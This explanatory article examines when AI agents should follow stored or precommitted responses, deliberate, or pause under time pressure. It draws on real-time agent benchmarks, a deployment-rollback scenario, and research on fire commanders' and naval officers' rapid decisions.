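# When AI agents should act on precommitted policies instead of deliberating under time pressure

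## The choice between acting, thinking and stopping

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. When something unexpected happens partway through, the agent can take an action chosen in advance, work out a new action and then take it, or stop somewhere safe and make a new plan before going on. Fire commanders, naval officers, pilots and surgeons face the same choice, often with seconds to make it. Any of the options can go wrong. The action chosen in advance may not fit the case, and the situation may get worse during the time spent thinking. Stopping helps only if the situation stays stable in the meantime.

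A *stored response* is an action that is ready before it is needed. A firefighter may have learned it from experience, an airline may have written it into a checklist, or a developer may have trained it into a model. A trained response exists only as a tendency in the model's behaviour, so nobody can look it up. *Deliberation* means working out afresh what to do, by diagnosing the situation or comparing options. *Re-planning* is deliberation that interrupts a plan the agent is already carrying out.

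A *holding state* is a condition in which the agent can stop acting for a known time without serious harm. An aircraft circling near a busy airport is in a holding state, and its crew can work out from the fuel on board how long it can keep circling. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a holding state, because other traffic could hit it.

Time affects this choice in two ways that are easy to confuse. The *time available* is how long the agent can wait before waiting removes an option or causes serious harm. The *loss from delay* is the harm or missed opportunity that builds up while the agent thinks. A passenger deciding whether to board a train loses nothing by waiting until the doors close, and then misses the train. A household with a dripping pipe has no such deadline, but it loses a little more water every hour it puts off the repair.

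### Habits and commitments

A stored response is not always binding. For example, a driver who habitually brakes at an amber light can notice a lorry close behind and drive on. A *precommitted policy* is a stored response that, under an arrangement made in advance, the agent must follow whenever its trigger occurs, without reconsidering. A *trigger* is an observable condition, chosen in advance, that starts a stored response or a re-think.

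People can bind themselves to a plan more or less tightly. Someone who keeps failing to save for retirement can join a workplace scheme that moves part of each month's pay into a fund and charges a penalty for withdrawals. That saver can still take the money out, but Odysseus left himself no escape. He wanted to hear the Sirens and feared what he would do when he heard them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to resist when he tried to get free. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses both cases. It also covers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who think that a rational agent often needs no such constraints. They have argued that adopting a plan can by itself make it rational to stick to the plan, even when some other action would now suit the agent as well or better.

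Philosophers disagree about how far a commitment should bind the person who made it. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. Anyone who forms the intention receives the money hours before the time to drink, so drinking then gains them nothing. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a person who did well to adopt the plan should drink anyway, while other philosophers find this completely counter-intuitive. Any commitment raises a milder version of this problem. Commitments are useful because they hold even when the reasons of the moment favor doing something else, but sometimes those reasons are right.

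Whether a software agent's rule works as a habit or a commitment depends largely on how the designer implements it. The designer can put the rule in a separate program that carries out the response as soon as the trigger occurs, whatever the language model is doing at the time. This comes close to a binding commitment. An instruction telling the model always to respond in a certain way is weaker, because the model may still reason its way to an exception.

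The saver and Odysseus both expect to want the wrong thing later. An agent short of time has another reason to decide in advance, because deliberation uses up time and computing power. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* starts from a design that Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed for agents with these limits. In their design, an intention is a commitment, and by default the agent ignores any option that conflicts with it. A separate component, the filter override, can make the agent consider a conflicting option. Cariani's example is a traveller who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. The traveller may reconsider the trip and still decide to go to New York.

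Cariani points out that the override has to take less effort to run than deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. The override also can't perfectly predict what deliberation would conclude, because an override that could do so would make deliberation unnecessary. The agent will therefore sometimes reopen a plan that was fine and sometimes carry on with one that it should have dropped.

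A *quick test* helps an agent decide whether to think more by briefly checking how harmful a delay would be, how harmful an error would be and how familiar the situation is. A precommitted policy doesn't allow such a test once its trigger has occurred, so the designer has to build any desired checks into the trigger.

Designers could in principle settle all of an agent's decisions before the task, so that it never has to deliberate during it. Pollack and Ringuette (1990) discussed attempts to do this in *Introducing the Tileworld*, and considered it an open question whether the method would work in complex domains. The opposite approach, deliberating about every decision, is reasonable when deliberation has almost no downside, and training has put most language-model agents close to that situation.

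### The waiting loop and the real-time loop

Developers train these agents on work such as coding, computer use and mathematics, where nothing changes until the agent acts (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, 2026). *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes most tests of agents the same way. One example is VendingBench, in which the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and which *ARE* (2025) contrasts with Gaia2's running clock. Time in VendingBench advances only when the agent acts, and news of customers' purchases arrives in a batch each simulated morning, so an agent could spend an hour setting the price of a chocolate bar without missing a sale.

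The software that runs such a task uses a waiting loop. It shows the agent the current state, pauses until the agent has chosen an action, applies the action, and shows the agent the resulting state. The state doesn't change during the pause, whether the agent reasons for ten seconds or ten hours, so long reasoning can only help, apart from the computing bill.

In the real-time loop, the software does not pause. It shows the agent the current state and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the software applies the agent's action, or a default action if the agent hasn't produced one. Either way, the state changes and the timer starts again.

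Schneider and colleagues describe the change of state in both loops with one rule, s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)), where the next state depends on the current state and the current action. The agent always chooses a(t) in the waiting loop, but in the real-time loop a(t) can also be a blank that stands for "no decision yet". If the timer is long enough, the agent always finishes, the blank never occurs, and the real-time loop becomes the waiting loop. Time pressure therefore depends on the speed of the agent relative to the speed of events. Experimenters often measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one after another, because the time a model takes grows almost in proportion to their number and the count does not depend on the hardware.

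A *real-time environment* changes while the agent is thinking, not only when it acts, though it may change slowly. In one Gaia2 task, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting to ask who should order the cab, then order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The simulated clock runs while the model composes its replies. Delays matter more in faster tasks, and current agents often need over ten seconds for a single action. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest agents, passed 9% of their minigames live and 75% with the game paused.

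The *default action* is what happens if the situation moves on before the agent has made a decision. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), it depends on the game. In Snake and the road-crossing game Freeway, the player's piece keeps moving in the same direction, while in the cooking game Overcooked, the agent's cook stands idle. A default action does not necessarily keep the agent safe while it reasons. A snake that keeps going straight eventually reaches a wall, and in the road-crossing game that Schneider and colleagues used, a car can hit the frog while it stands still in its lane.

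Schneider and colleagues class that collision as a *real-time error*, a failure caused by not acting before the situation changed. If the frog hops in front of a car the agent could see coming, the agent has made a *logic error*, meaning it chose the wrong action given the information it had. Real-time errors cannot occur in the waiting loop, so an agent trained only there gets no practice avoiding them. Slow reasoning can also make an action outdated by the time the agent takes it. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that planned a route from a position the snake had already left, then followed the plan and steered the snake into a wall.

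### A software update that begins to fail

The same choice arises outside games, in ordinary office computing. Suppose an agent is installing new software on 100 servers that process a company's customer payments. After it finishes 40 servers, 20 of the 1,000 payments made each minute start to fail.

The agent's stored response is to restore the old version. It could instead spend five minutes on diagnosis and then decide. Or it could stop with 40 servers on the new version and 60 on the old, and re-plan from there.

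The agent does not know whether the new version is the cause. Failures that begin during an update suggest that the update caused them, but a bank's systems or a network link could have developed a fault in the same minute. In that case, restoring the old version would not fix the failures, and the agent would have wasted its effort. Comparing the updated servers with the others would help. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017), an engineer's account of practice at Google, recommends separate error figures for each version, because a fault that affects a small share of requests may not show in the overall figures until most of the servers have the new software.

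Hilton argues firmly for acting. When a team at Google finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release, it restores the old version (a rollback) before investigating. Google had seen the tempting alternative, a quick repair written while the service is failing, miss the original problem or make things worse. On this view, the agent needs only a reasonable suspicion that the new version is at fault, and updates cause so many failures that suspicion will usually be reasonable.

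But the advice assumes that a rollback is easy and reliably low-risk. Hilton gives a case where it is neither. A new release needs an extra database column, so the engineers change the database, and then they find a fault in the release. If they restore the old version, it has to run with a database layout that nobody has tested it on. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* also warns that rolling back could cause errors for customers, and Amazon's engineers prepare for a rollback before every deployment. For the agent with the payment servers, the time available may therefore end at a particular step of the update, long before the failed payments have added up to much.

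Stopping halfway may be less cautious than it looks. Engineers often give a new version to part of a service for a limited time and compare that part with the rest before they continue, as Google's *Canarying Releases* describes. But they plan the mixture in advance and usually keep the new version's share much smaller than the rest. Forty servers in 100 is a large share, and the two versions in the example may not work well together for long. Payments also keep failing while the agent holds, so whether this is a holding state depends on how many failed payments amount to serious harm and whether the rate stays at 20 a minute.

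The default action also matters. If the installation program moves on to the next server whenever the agent has given no order, the update will finish while the agent is still investigating it, provided the agent thinks for long enough. A designer can prevent this by making the program halt by default, but has to think of it beforehand.

An assessor who looks only at the outcome may misjudge whatever the agent does. The agent makes a real-time error if it keeps reading logs while payment failures multiply, when rolling back promptly would have ended them. It makes a logic error if it restores the old version to fix the failures even though its data show payments failing just as often on that version. It makes neither error if it restores the old version on a reasonable suspicion that later proves wrong.

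The designer has to decide before the first payment fails when this agent should act at once on the response it has ready, when it should think first while 20 more payments fail every minute, and when it is safe to stop with the update half done. These choices depend on one another, because a dependable holding state reduces the harm done while the agent thinks, and the agent has less need to think if the company has tested a rollback.

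## How experienced fire commanders decide in under a minute

Fire commanders usually have less time than the agent with the payment servers. They must decide where to send crews and equipment while the fire grows, and decision analysis, the textbook method of choosing, is far too slow for that. In decision analysis, a person lists the possible actions and the possible outcomes of each, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

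In 1985 a small psychology firm in Ohio, funded by the US Army, studied how fire commanders make decisions. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that the commanders hardly ever compared options. The researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two, and had thought even that was a radical idea.

The researchers interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years of firefighting experience and a minimum of 12. The officers described 32 incidents (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak), all challenging or unusual. Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went through the timeline step by step, asking what the officer had seen and known, what he or she had been trying to do, and what other actions he or she had thought of.

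The researchers counted a decision wherever a commander could have acted differently, and found 156. The commanders often insisted that they had made no decision at these moments, so the interviewers had to look for alternatives, sometimes by asking what a foolish novice might have tried. The researchers then sorted the decisions by how the commander had arrived at the action.

| How the commander chose | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total | Under a minute |
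|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 10 | 117 | 127 | 114 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 | 122 |

A commander who recognised a familiar type of situation, such as an ordinary house fire, knew the usual way to fight it. These are stored responses, learned at hundreds of earlier fires that had merged in memory. Commanders recalled one particular event in only three decisions. In one of these, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back.

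Commanders made 122 decisions in under a minute, 15 in one to two minutes, 10 in two to five minutes and 9 in more than five. All nine of the slowest came from a single fire at an oil pumping station. Commanders did not compare options in any of the 39 decisions they made with a life at risk.

### Weaknesses in the counts

The figure of under a minute covers only the time commanders took to choose an action. It excludes the time they spent working out what the fire was doing, and Klein and colleagues came to think that working this out was often the more important part of the decision. The researchers also had to turn vague answers into numbers, so if an officer said "immediately", they recorded less than a minute.

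The interviews relied on memory. Nineteen of the 32 incidents had happened within the past year, but four were more than five years old, and an officer could easily have forgotten an option that came to mind for two seconds. Psychologists had also shown that people can be wrong about how they reached a judgment. The interviewers tried to limit this by asking what the officer saw, heard and thought at a given moment instead of simply asking why.

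Sorting the decisions took a good deal of inference. The researchers read and questioned each other's coding, but they didn't formally test whether two people working separately would put the same decision in the same category. The total of 156 also depends partly on what they chose to count. They included moments when only a novice would have seen an alternative, which probably raised the share of decisions that looked like recognition.

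Other features of the study should have made comparison look more common. The interviewers probed first for comparisons and looked for another description of a decision only when they found none. They also chose hard incidents, where an expert would have had most reason to weigh options, yet the officers still said they hadn't. So the finding that comparison was rare is more secure than the exact share of 127 in 156. Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model they drew from them.

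### From recognition to action

In the recognition-primed decision model, a commander's decision starts with cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the layout of the building or the feel of a roof underfoot. One commander went up onto a factory roof after his crew reported that it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter, but he could tell that this one really was. He ordered everyone off and concluded that the fire was burning directly below.

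When the cues match a familiar type of situation, the commander knows at once what should happen next, which goals are realistic and which action is usual. For example, if the hoses are reaching the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. Commanders can also use such expectations to detect a wrong match, as one did when he pulled his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed.

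An apartment building fire shows how these fit together. The commander found flames climbing a laundry chute from the basement. He expected the fire to keep rising but thought he could contain it, so he sent a hose to the second floor to hit it from above. Then he learned that it had passed the third floor, and saw smoke coming from under the roof. This changed his view of the situation and, with it, his plan. He pictured the fire spreading along the top-floor corridor, gave up containment as his main goal, and called for more crews to search for residents.

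*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes three forms of the process. In the simplest, the commander recognises the situation and takes the usual action at once, as with the call for more crews. In the second, if there is time, the commander first imagines carrying the action out. In the third, the imagined action fails, and the commander either adjusts it or drops it and tries the next one.

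The commander of a rescue squad used his imagination in this way at a car crash. The driver lay unconscious inside, none of the doors worked, and firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic tool that standard procedure required. The commander saw that the roof supports had been cut through and realised that his crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds picturing each movement, ran through it again and gave the order, and the rescue worked.

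In another rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a motorway bridge. The commander first thought of the usual harness, but it straps on from the front, and he saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, and couldn't find a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens from behind with one buckle. He considered all four ideas in less than a minute, one at a time, without comparing them.

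In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) adds a step for situations that don't fit a familiar pattern. The commander tries to explain what is happening, and looks for a new explanation if the evidence contradicts the first. This diagnosis is a form of deliberation, but the commander can do it without comparing actions.

The commander accepts the first action that seems workable. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing in the 1950s, but did not explain how people find an acceptable option without first producing a long list. In the model, they can do so because experience usually makes their first idea a reasonable one. Accepting the first workable action also means that the commander has something to do at any moment. Someone halfway through comparing options has no answer yet, like an agent whose timer runs out while it is still reasoning.

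Copying the experts' actions into a rulebook would miss much of their skill. Klein and colleagues looked for decisions that followed a plain rule a complete novice could safely apply, and found none. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" only helps someone who can tell that the roof is about to collapse. Commanders also know that water sprayed from the wrong side can drive a fire further into a house, which the instruction to spray water on the source of the fire leaves out. For an AI agent, too, it may be easier to list the responses than to specify when each one applies.

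### The pumping station fire

The oil fire put experienced firefighters in a situation they did not recognise. On a Christmas Eve, a storage tank ruptured at a station that pumped oil and gas to the American Midwest. Flames rose more than 50 feet, and the wind made the air feel like minus 40 degrees. Six small-town fire companies arrived, but the site had no hydrants and they had very little of the foam needed to smother burning oil.

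The chiefs worried most about a full tank that was burning around its rim. Crews had put out such fires before by climbing the tank, but the chiefs thought this one might burst. They parked a ladder truck on the highway and sprayed foam from there, but the wind broke the foam up before it could cover the flames. They then had steel pipes made to carry foam over the rim, but the heat burned the foam off. After two days, the commander recalled, "our heads were like stone," and they stopped for a day just to plan.

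The fire took a week to contain. A team from an oil company climbed the tank but failed, hampered by a truck short of fuel and a faulty pump. Then two men arrived from a firm experienced with fires of this size. The chiefs saw at once that the men knew what equipment to order and how to run the operation, and their firm put the fire out.

Commanders matched the situation to a familiar type in 10 of 22 decisions at the pumping station, compared with 117 of 134 at the other incidents. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to experience, saying the chiefs had no familiar type to match and so had to search for options and evaluate each one. The specialists quickly took charge of the same fire, which supports this explanation.

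But the chiefs were also deciding as a group, and people in a group have to voice their options to agree on one. They were under less pressure too. The researchers rated 19 of the 22 decisions at the two lower levels of urgency, where the fire was stable or might grow, compared with 42 of the 134 elsewhere. This was also a single fire, described by two officers. The case is consistent with the idea that people compare options when recognition fails, but the chiefs may have compared options because they had more time and were deciding together.

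### Novices and forest fires

In 1987, Calderwood, Crandall and Klein compared 12 expert and 12 novice commanders of city fire crews. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) reports that the novices weighed options more often and relied less on recognition. The difference was probably one of degree, since fewer than 12.5% of the decisions in the 1987 study involved comparing options. When commanders did deliberate, they thought more about what was happening than about what to do.

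Novices at city fires compared options more often than experts did, so haste alone doesn't explain why experts seldom compared them. This suggests that experience makes some comparisons unnecessary. Novices shouldn't necessarily stop comparing, though, because their first idea may be a bad one.

Taynor and colleagues then tested the model where commanders had more time and more people to consult. Two observers lived for eight days with the teams fighting a group of forest fires that burned for a month and involved about 4,000 people. They collected 110 decisions from 17 commanders with a median of 24 years' experience. Decisions typically took between five minutes and an hour, though commanders made nearly a third of them in under 30 seconds.

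The forest commanders relied less on recognition. In 51% of decisions, the commander identified the situation and chose an action without comparing alternatives for either, while in 45% the commander compared possible actions at some stage. A difference in definitions explains only a small part of the gap from the 1985 figure of 81%. The earlier study's definition of recognition ignored any weighing of rival explanations of the situation, and by that definition the forest commanders' figure would have been 55%.

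Commanders compared actions in 38% of decisions about their own jobs, such as where to cut a firebreak, and in 61% of decisions that involved dealing with other parts of the organisation. Taynor and colleagues attribute the difference to the commanders having more experience of firefighting than of management. Negotiations may also require people to consider several options, however experienced they are.

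One commander in that study used both a prepared response and deliberation within a few hours. He had 80 people working on a steep slope in poor visibility when the smoke began to lift and the fire grew more active. He chose the creek below as a refuge and told the crews what to do if the fire threatened them. When observers reported smoke lower down on their side of the ridge, he sent everyone to the creek at once. Shortly afterwards they heard the fire coming. At the creek he spent several minutes weighing whether to stay or move downstream, and once the crews were safe he compared two routes back to camp. He had prepared the move to the creek only minutes before he ordered it, while he still had time to think.

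This study also answers some of the doubts about the first. Two people separately coded a sample of 18 decisions and agreed on 94% of the codes for how the commander chose the action and 89% of the judgments about whether the commander had recognised the situation. Memory did not seem to create the impression of instant decisions. Instant recognition followed by automatic action made up 38% of the decisions recorded during the fire and 23% of those recorded three or five months later, a difference that could be chance. But the researchers asked about only five decisions at the moment the commander made them, and Klein's firm carried out all three studies.

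### What helmet cameras recorded

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted cameras to the helmets of British incident commanders and analysed 33 real incidents, so they did not have to rely on memory. They labelled each stretch of footage as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out, and examined which activity followed which. *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* (Cohen-Hatton and Honey, 2015) reports that after assessing, commanders were more likely to go straight to action than to form a plan, even at the start of an incident, when one would most expect planning.

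Direct observation therefore partly supports the interviews, since experienced commanders often act without any visible planning. But a commander who silently weighed two options would look the same on camera as one who recognised the situation at a glance. Cohen-Hatton and Honey leave both readings open. Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services* is less careful and presents the footage as evidence that firefighters relied on instinct and experience.

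The same page describes a later analysis in which groups of senior officials in simulated major emergencies also made limited use of alternative options. That makes it a little less likely that the chiefs at the pumping station compared options only because they met as a group.

Cohen-Hatton and Honey then tested whether training could change the pattern. They gave half of their 80 commanders about an hour of standard training, and taught the other half to ask three questions before acting: why am I doing this, what do I expect to happen, and are the benefits worth the risks? The commanders handled simulated incidents in virtual reality, on a training ground or at a real burning building. Those with standard training moved from assessment to action just as commanders had at real incidents. Those who had learned the questions formed plans more often.

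The questions did not measurably slow the commanders' reactions to unexpected events. In virtual reality, commanders who used them reacted in 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.7 for the others. At the burning building, those who used them took 2.7 seconds and the others 1.5. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the fire test had 12 commanders in each group and could have been too small to detect a real delay. The training may also have taught people to voice plans they would otherwise have kept to themselves. That would still help their crews, but it would be weak evidence of how commanders think.

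### Whether the choices were good

None of these studies shows that the commanders chose well. Klein and colleagues described how commanders decided and noticed some errors, but did not score the decisions. Cohen-Hatton and Honey did not measure decision quality either. Even a good order may not produce a good result. *A Preliminary Examination of Command and Control by Incident Commanders* (Groenendaal and Helsloot, 2016) used helmet-camera recordings from 55 Dutch incidents and found that commanders could influence front-line work but generally did not control it.

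The rescue on the motorway bridge nearly ended badly. While the crew struggled with a second piece of equipment, the woman began to roll off the support, and the commander had her lowered towards firefighters on a ladder below. She was wearing a ladder belt, which is made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and she slipped through it and fell. The crew on the ladder caught her.

The commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, so the idea hadn't occurred to him. It might have if he had deliberated longer, but she might also have fallen in the meantime.

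Klein later reviewed a database of decisions, found 25 that had been labelled poor, and concluded that inexperience was by far the most common reason. This fits the model, which relies on experience to make the first idea good. But a list of bad decisions can't show how often experts, or anyone else, decide badly.

The studies also provide little evidence about precommitted policies, because none of them compared commanders who had to follow a rule with commanders who could set it aside. The commanders they studied were free to drop the usual action and sometimes did. If standard procedure had bound the officer at the car crash, he would have waited for the hydraulic tool. A binding rule on the bridge could have put the woman in a harness that the commander already knew was wrong for her. The commanders' stored responses were habits they could check when they had a few seconds to spare. A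 binding policy removes that check, which helps only if people under pressure would use the check more often to abandon a good response than to catch a bad one.

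## How experts judge whether to stop and think

A commander with a few seconds to spare must judge whether to use them to check his first idea. The recognition-primed decision model allows for a check when there is time, but it doesn't explain how people judge whether they have time or whether the idea needs checking. Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996) addressed this in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* with the recognition/metacognition model, which adds metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In this model, people get a first answer by recognition, as fire commanders do, and may then look for flaws in it and repair them.

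### Finding and repairing flaws

In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996) give the example of an Army planner trying to predict where an enemy will attack. The enemy has had most of its recent success in the south. Its best supplies and roads are also there, as is the city it probably wants. The planner immediately recognises the signs of a southern attack.

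He could stop there or begin *critiquing*, which means searching the answer for gaps, conflicts and unreliable assumptions. He finds two gaps. Nobody has yet seen the preparations that normally come before an attack, such as massed artillery, and he hasn't compared the enemy's northern and southern forces.

*Correcting* means repairing such flaws by gathering information, searching memory or changing an assumption. The planner compares the two forces and concludes that the northern one is stronger, better led and more skilled at crossing rivers. This fills a gap in his account but creates a conflict, because these facts point to an attack in the north. He resolves the conflict by assuming that the enemy will stage a diversion in the north while its main force attacks in the south. His account is now consistent, but he has no evidence for the diversion it depends on.

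The planner has still learned what he must believe to keep expecting a southern attack. He can look for signs of a diversion, or decide that a diversion is too far-fetched and try another explanation. Cohen and his co-authors analysed 34 interviews with Army staff and found that proficient planners tended to fill gaps and explain conflicts first, and only then ask whether they could believe the assumptions they had made.

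One reason given for preferring this method to assigning probabilities is that nobody can picture or plan for an enemy that is 70% hostile. That reason rests on the limits of human imagination, so it applies less to a program, which can calculate with a probability without picturing anything.

### The three questions

People can't critique every answer, and in combat they can't spend long deciding whether to critique one. In the model, they decide with a quick test, which Freeman and Cohen expressed as three questions in *Training Metacognitive Skills for Situation Assessment* (1994). Is there time before I have to commit myself? Would an error have serious consequences? Is the situation unfamiliar, or is something wrong with my current answer? A person should think more if all three answers are yes, and otherwise should act on the answer already in hand.

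The test can be a conscious check or an almost automatic reaction. People repeat it as they go and stop thinking once the risk of further delay outweighs the likely benefit.

The later *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) keeps the three conditions but also describes the test as a balance between them. The two versions can lead to different decisions. Suppose a situation looks familiar, an error would kill hundreds of people and a ten-second check would do no harm. Under the strict rule, which requires all three conditions before stopping to think, familiarity alone is enough reason to act at once. If the conditions are weighed against each other, a slight doubt would justify the ten seconds. The strict rule is quicker to apply and easier to write into software, but it relies heavily on people noticing when a situation is unfamiliar.

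There is little direct evidence that people use the test. In a 1993 pilot study at an Army base, officers rated how strongly time, stakes and familiarity affected the attention they gave to problems in a scenario, and their ratings suggested that all three mattered. But the ratings were self-reports, so they have the same weakness as the fire commanders' interviews.

### How senior naval officers buy time

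The naval version of the model draws on interviews about nine incidents in places such as the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. In each, officers had to decide whether to engage an aircraft or vessel of unknown intent without declared hostilities. The best-known cases of this kind are the accidents involving the USS Vincennes and the USS Stark, in which such decisions went wrong in opposite ways. In the interviews, experienced and junior officers differed on each of the quick test's questions.

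Junior officers usually judged how much time they had from the official range of the opponent's weapons. Once their ship was within that range, they stopped thinking and were ready to shoot. Senior officers estimated the time for the particular opponent and occasion. They considered the distance from which that opponent's forces had actually fired in the past, whether the night was moonless, and what the pilot would have to do before firing, such as change altitude, which would warn them.

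An officer can have minutes longer to decide if he judges an approaching aircraft by how its country's pilots have behaved in the past instead of by the manual. Suppose the aircraft is 60 miles away and closing at 8 miles a minute, and the manual lists its missile's range as 40 miles. An officer who goes by the manual has two and a half minutes to decide. If that country's pilots have never fired from more than 20 miles away, an officer who goes by their record has five minutes.

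The longer estimate is also more dangerous, because this pilot may be the first to fire from 35 miles. Senior officers reduced the danger by making contingency plans and setting tripwires, which are triggers in the sense used here, so that the ship could respond as fast as possible if an attack began. An officer who has weapons ready, and knows which change in the aircraft's behaviour will make him use them, can keep thinking for longer. This works only if the trigger comes early enough for the ship to respond.

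When judging how serious an error would be, junior officers thought mainly about the survival of their own ship and the destruction of hostile forces. Senior officers gave more weight to longer-term consequences, including an international incident and damage to their own careers. It isn't clear that anyone would want an AI agent to copy this concern for careers.

Junior and senior officers were equally quick to notice a fast aircraft heading towards them. Junior officers were also good at spotting departures from routine, such as an aircraft outside the commercial air corridors. But they were more likely to conclude that an aircraft was hostile because it did not fit a routine pattern and partly fitted an attack. Senior officers were quicker to notice details that did not fit an attack. For example, the aircraft might be too far away to have detected the ship, or it might have flown past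 a more valuable target.

One captain used all of this while escorting a flagship through the Strait of Hormuz. Two Iranian fighters took off and circled their airport in widening loops until the ship was within range of their weapons. On each loop they locked onto it with the radar used to aim missiles, which was enough for the rules of engagement to allow the captain to fire. He thought that real attackers would have come in low and fast instead of circling in broad daylight. He still brought the ship's defences to a high state of readiness in case they attacked, and waited. He concluded that the pilots only meant to harass him. If he had been bound by a precommitted policy of firing on any aircraft that locked on, he could not have acted on that judgment.

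These contrasts show how officers described their thinking, but not whether senior officers were right more often. Interviews also over-represent people who survived their decisions, and a captain who waited and lost his ship might have reasoned the same way.

### The slow aircraft

In another incident, a low-flying aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran. It emitted no radar signals and did not answer the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. These signs suggested an attack, but the aircraft was flying slowly, which attackers don't normally do.

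The air defence officer could think of an innocent explanation. Friendly pilots sometimes switch off their transponders, the devices that answer the challenge, before flying near hostile territory, and then forget to switch them back on. He instead assumed that the aircraft was hostile and tried to explain why it was slow.

A pilot searching for the ship by eye would have flown a search pattern, but this one was flying in a straight line. A pilot who already knew the ship's position from intelligence gathered on shore would have been heading directly for it, and this one wasn't. If the pilot had been searching by radar, the ship would have detected the signals. The remaining possibility was that the pilot meant to fire blind and hope to hit something. The officer couldn't test this and thought it unlikely, although he recalled that it had happened once.

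He therefore held his fire and aimed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The pilot immediately switched on the transponder, which identified the aircraft as friendly.

All the conditions of the quick test held. The officer had some time, a mistake could have killed a friendly crew, and the aircraft fitted no familiar pattern. His reasoning made the hostile explanation implausible enough to justify a less drastic step, though it did not prove that the aircraft was harmless. The radar warning was quick, did no damage and was likely to draw an informative reaction. An agent may also gain more from a third option like this than from further thought about the first two.

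The warning would also have given a hostile pilot information, and the delay would have let him get closer. The method worked in this one incident, where the innocent explanation happened to be true.

### Can people learn to do this?

Cohen and his co-authors turned the model into a course and tested it on officers three times. The Navy version taught officers to build a story around their first assessment, including what must already have happened and what should happen next if it were true. They then tested the story against the facts, judged how far they had stretched it to fit, and planned for the possibility that it was wrong. In one exercise, the instructor told them that an infallible crystal ball showed their conclusion was false, and asked them to explain the evidence another way. Once they had, the instructor said the crystal ball showed that explanation was false too. The course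 also covered the quick test.

| | Navy school, Newport | Naval graduate school, Monterey | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers analysed | 40 trained, 20 untrained | 35, all trained | 29 trained, 8 untrained |
| Length of training | 90 minutes | 4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Course covered the quick test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy clearly improved | In 1 of 2 scenarios | In 1 of 2 scenarios | On 2 of 8 problems |

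In both Navy experiments, the officers sat at simulated ship's displays and tracked unidentified aircraft and vessels. The researchers paused each scenario three times and asked the officers in writing what a particular contact intended and what they would do about it. They counted an assessment as accurate if it matched that of the retired naval officer who had designed the scenarios.

In one scenario at Newport, 77% of trained officers agreed with him, compared with 43% of untrained officers. At Monterey, agreement in one scenario rose from 60% before training to 81% afterwards, though the rise was statistically significant only at the first pause. Training made no difference to accuracy in the other scenario in either experiment.

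The training had a more consistent effect on how officers reasoned. Trained officers at Newport found 1.4 pieces of conflicting evidence at each pause, compared with 0.9 for the others. They were also about twice as likely to write a contingency plan for engaging the contact, though only 13% did so at a typical pause. At Monterey, arguments based on a contact's speed, course and other movements fell from 61% of all arguments to 51%, as officers began to consider goals, opportunities and other matters that senior officers had raised in the interviews.

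Some results at Newport were weaker. Trained officers there offered slightly more alternative assessments and more explanations of conflicting evidence, but either difference could have been due to chance. One worry had been that teaching officers to doubt themselves would make them less confident, but the training did not have that effect in either experiment.

The researchers analysed officers' intended actions only at Newport. In the scenario where accuracy improved, an approaching contact might have been taking part in a search and rescue, or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers more often proposed sending fighters towards it or aiming radar at it, while trained officers more often offered to help with the rescue. These differences were also not statistically significant by the usual standard. Nobody could manoeuvre the ship or fire during the test, so the results cover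 only the actions officers wrote down.

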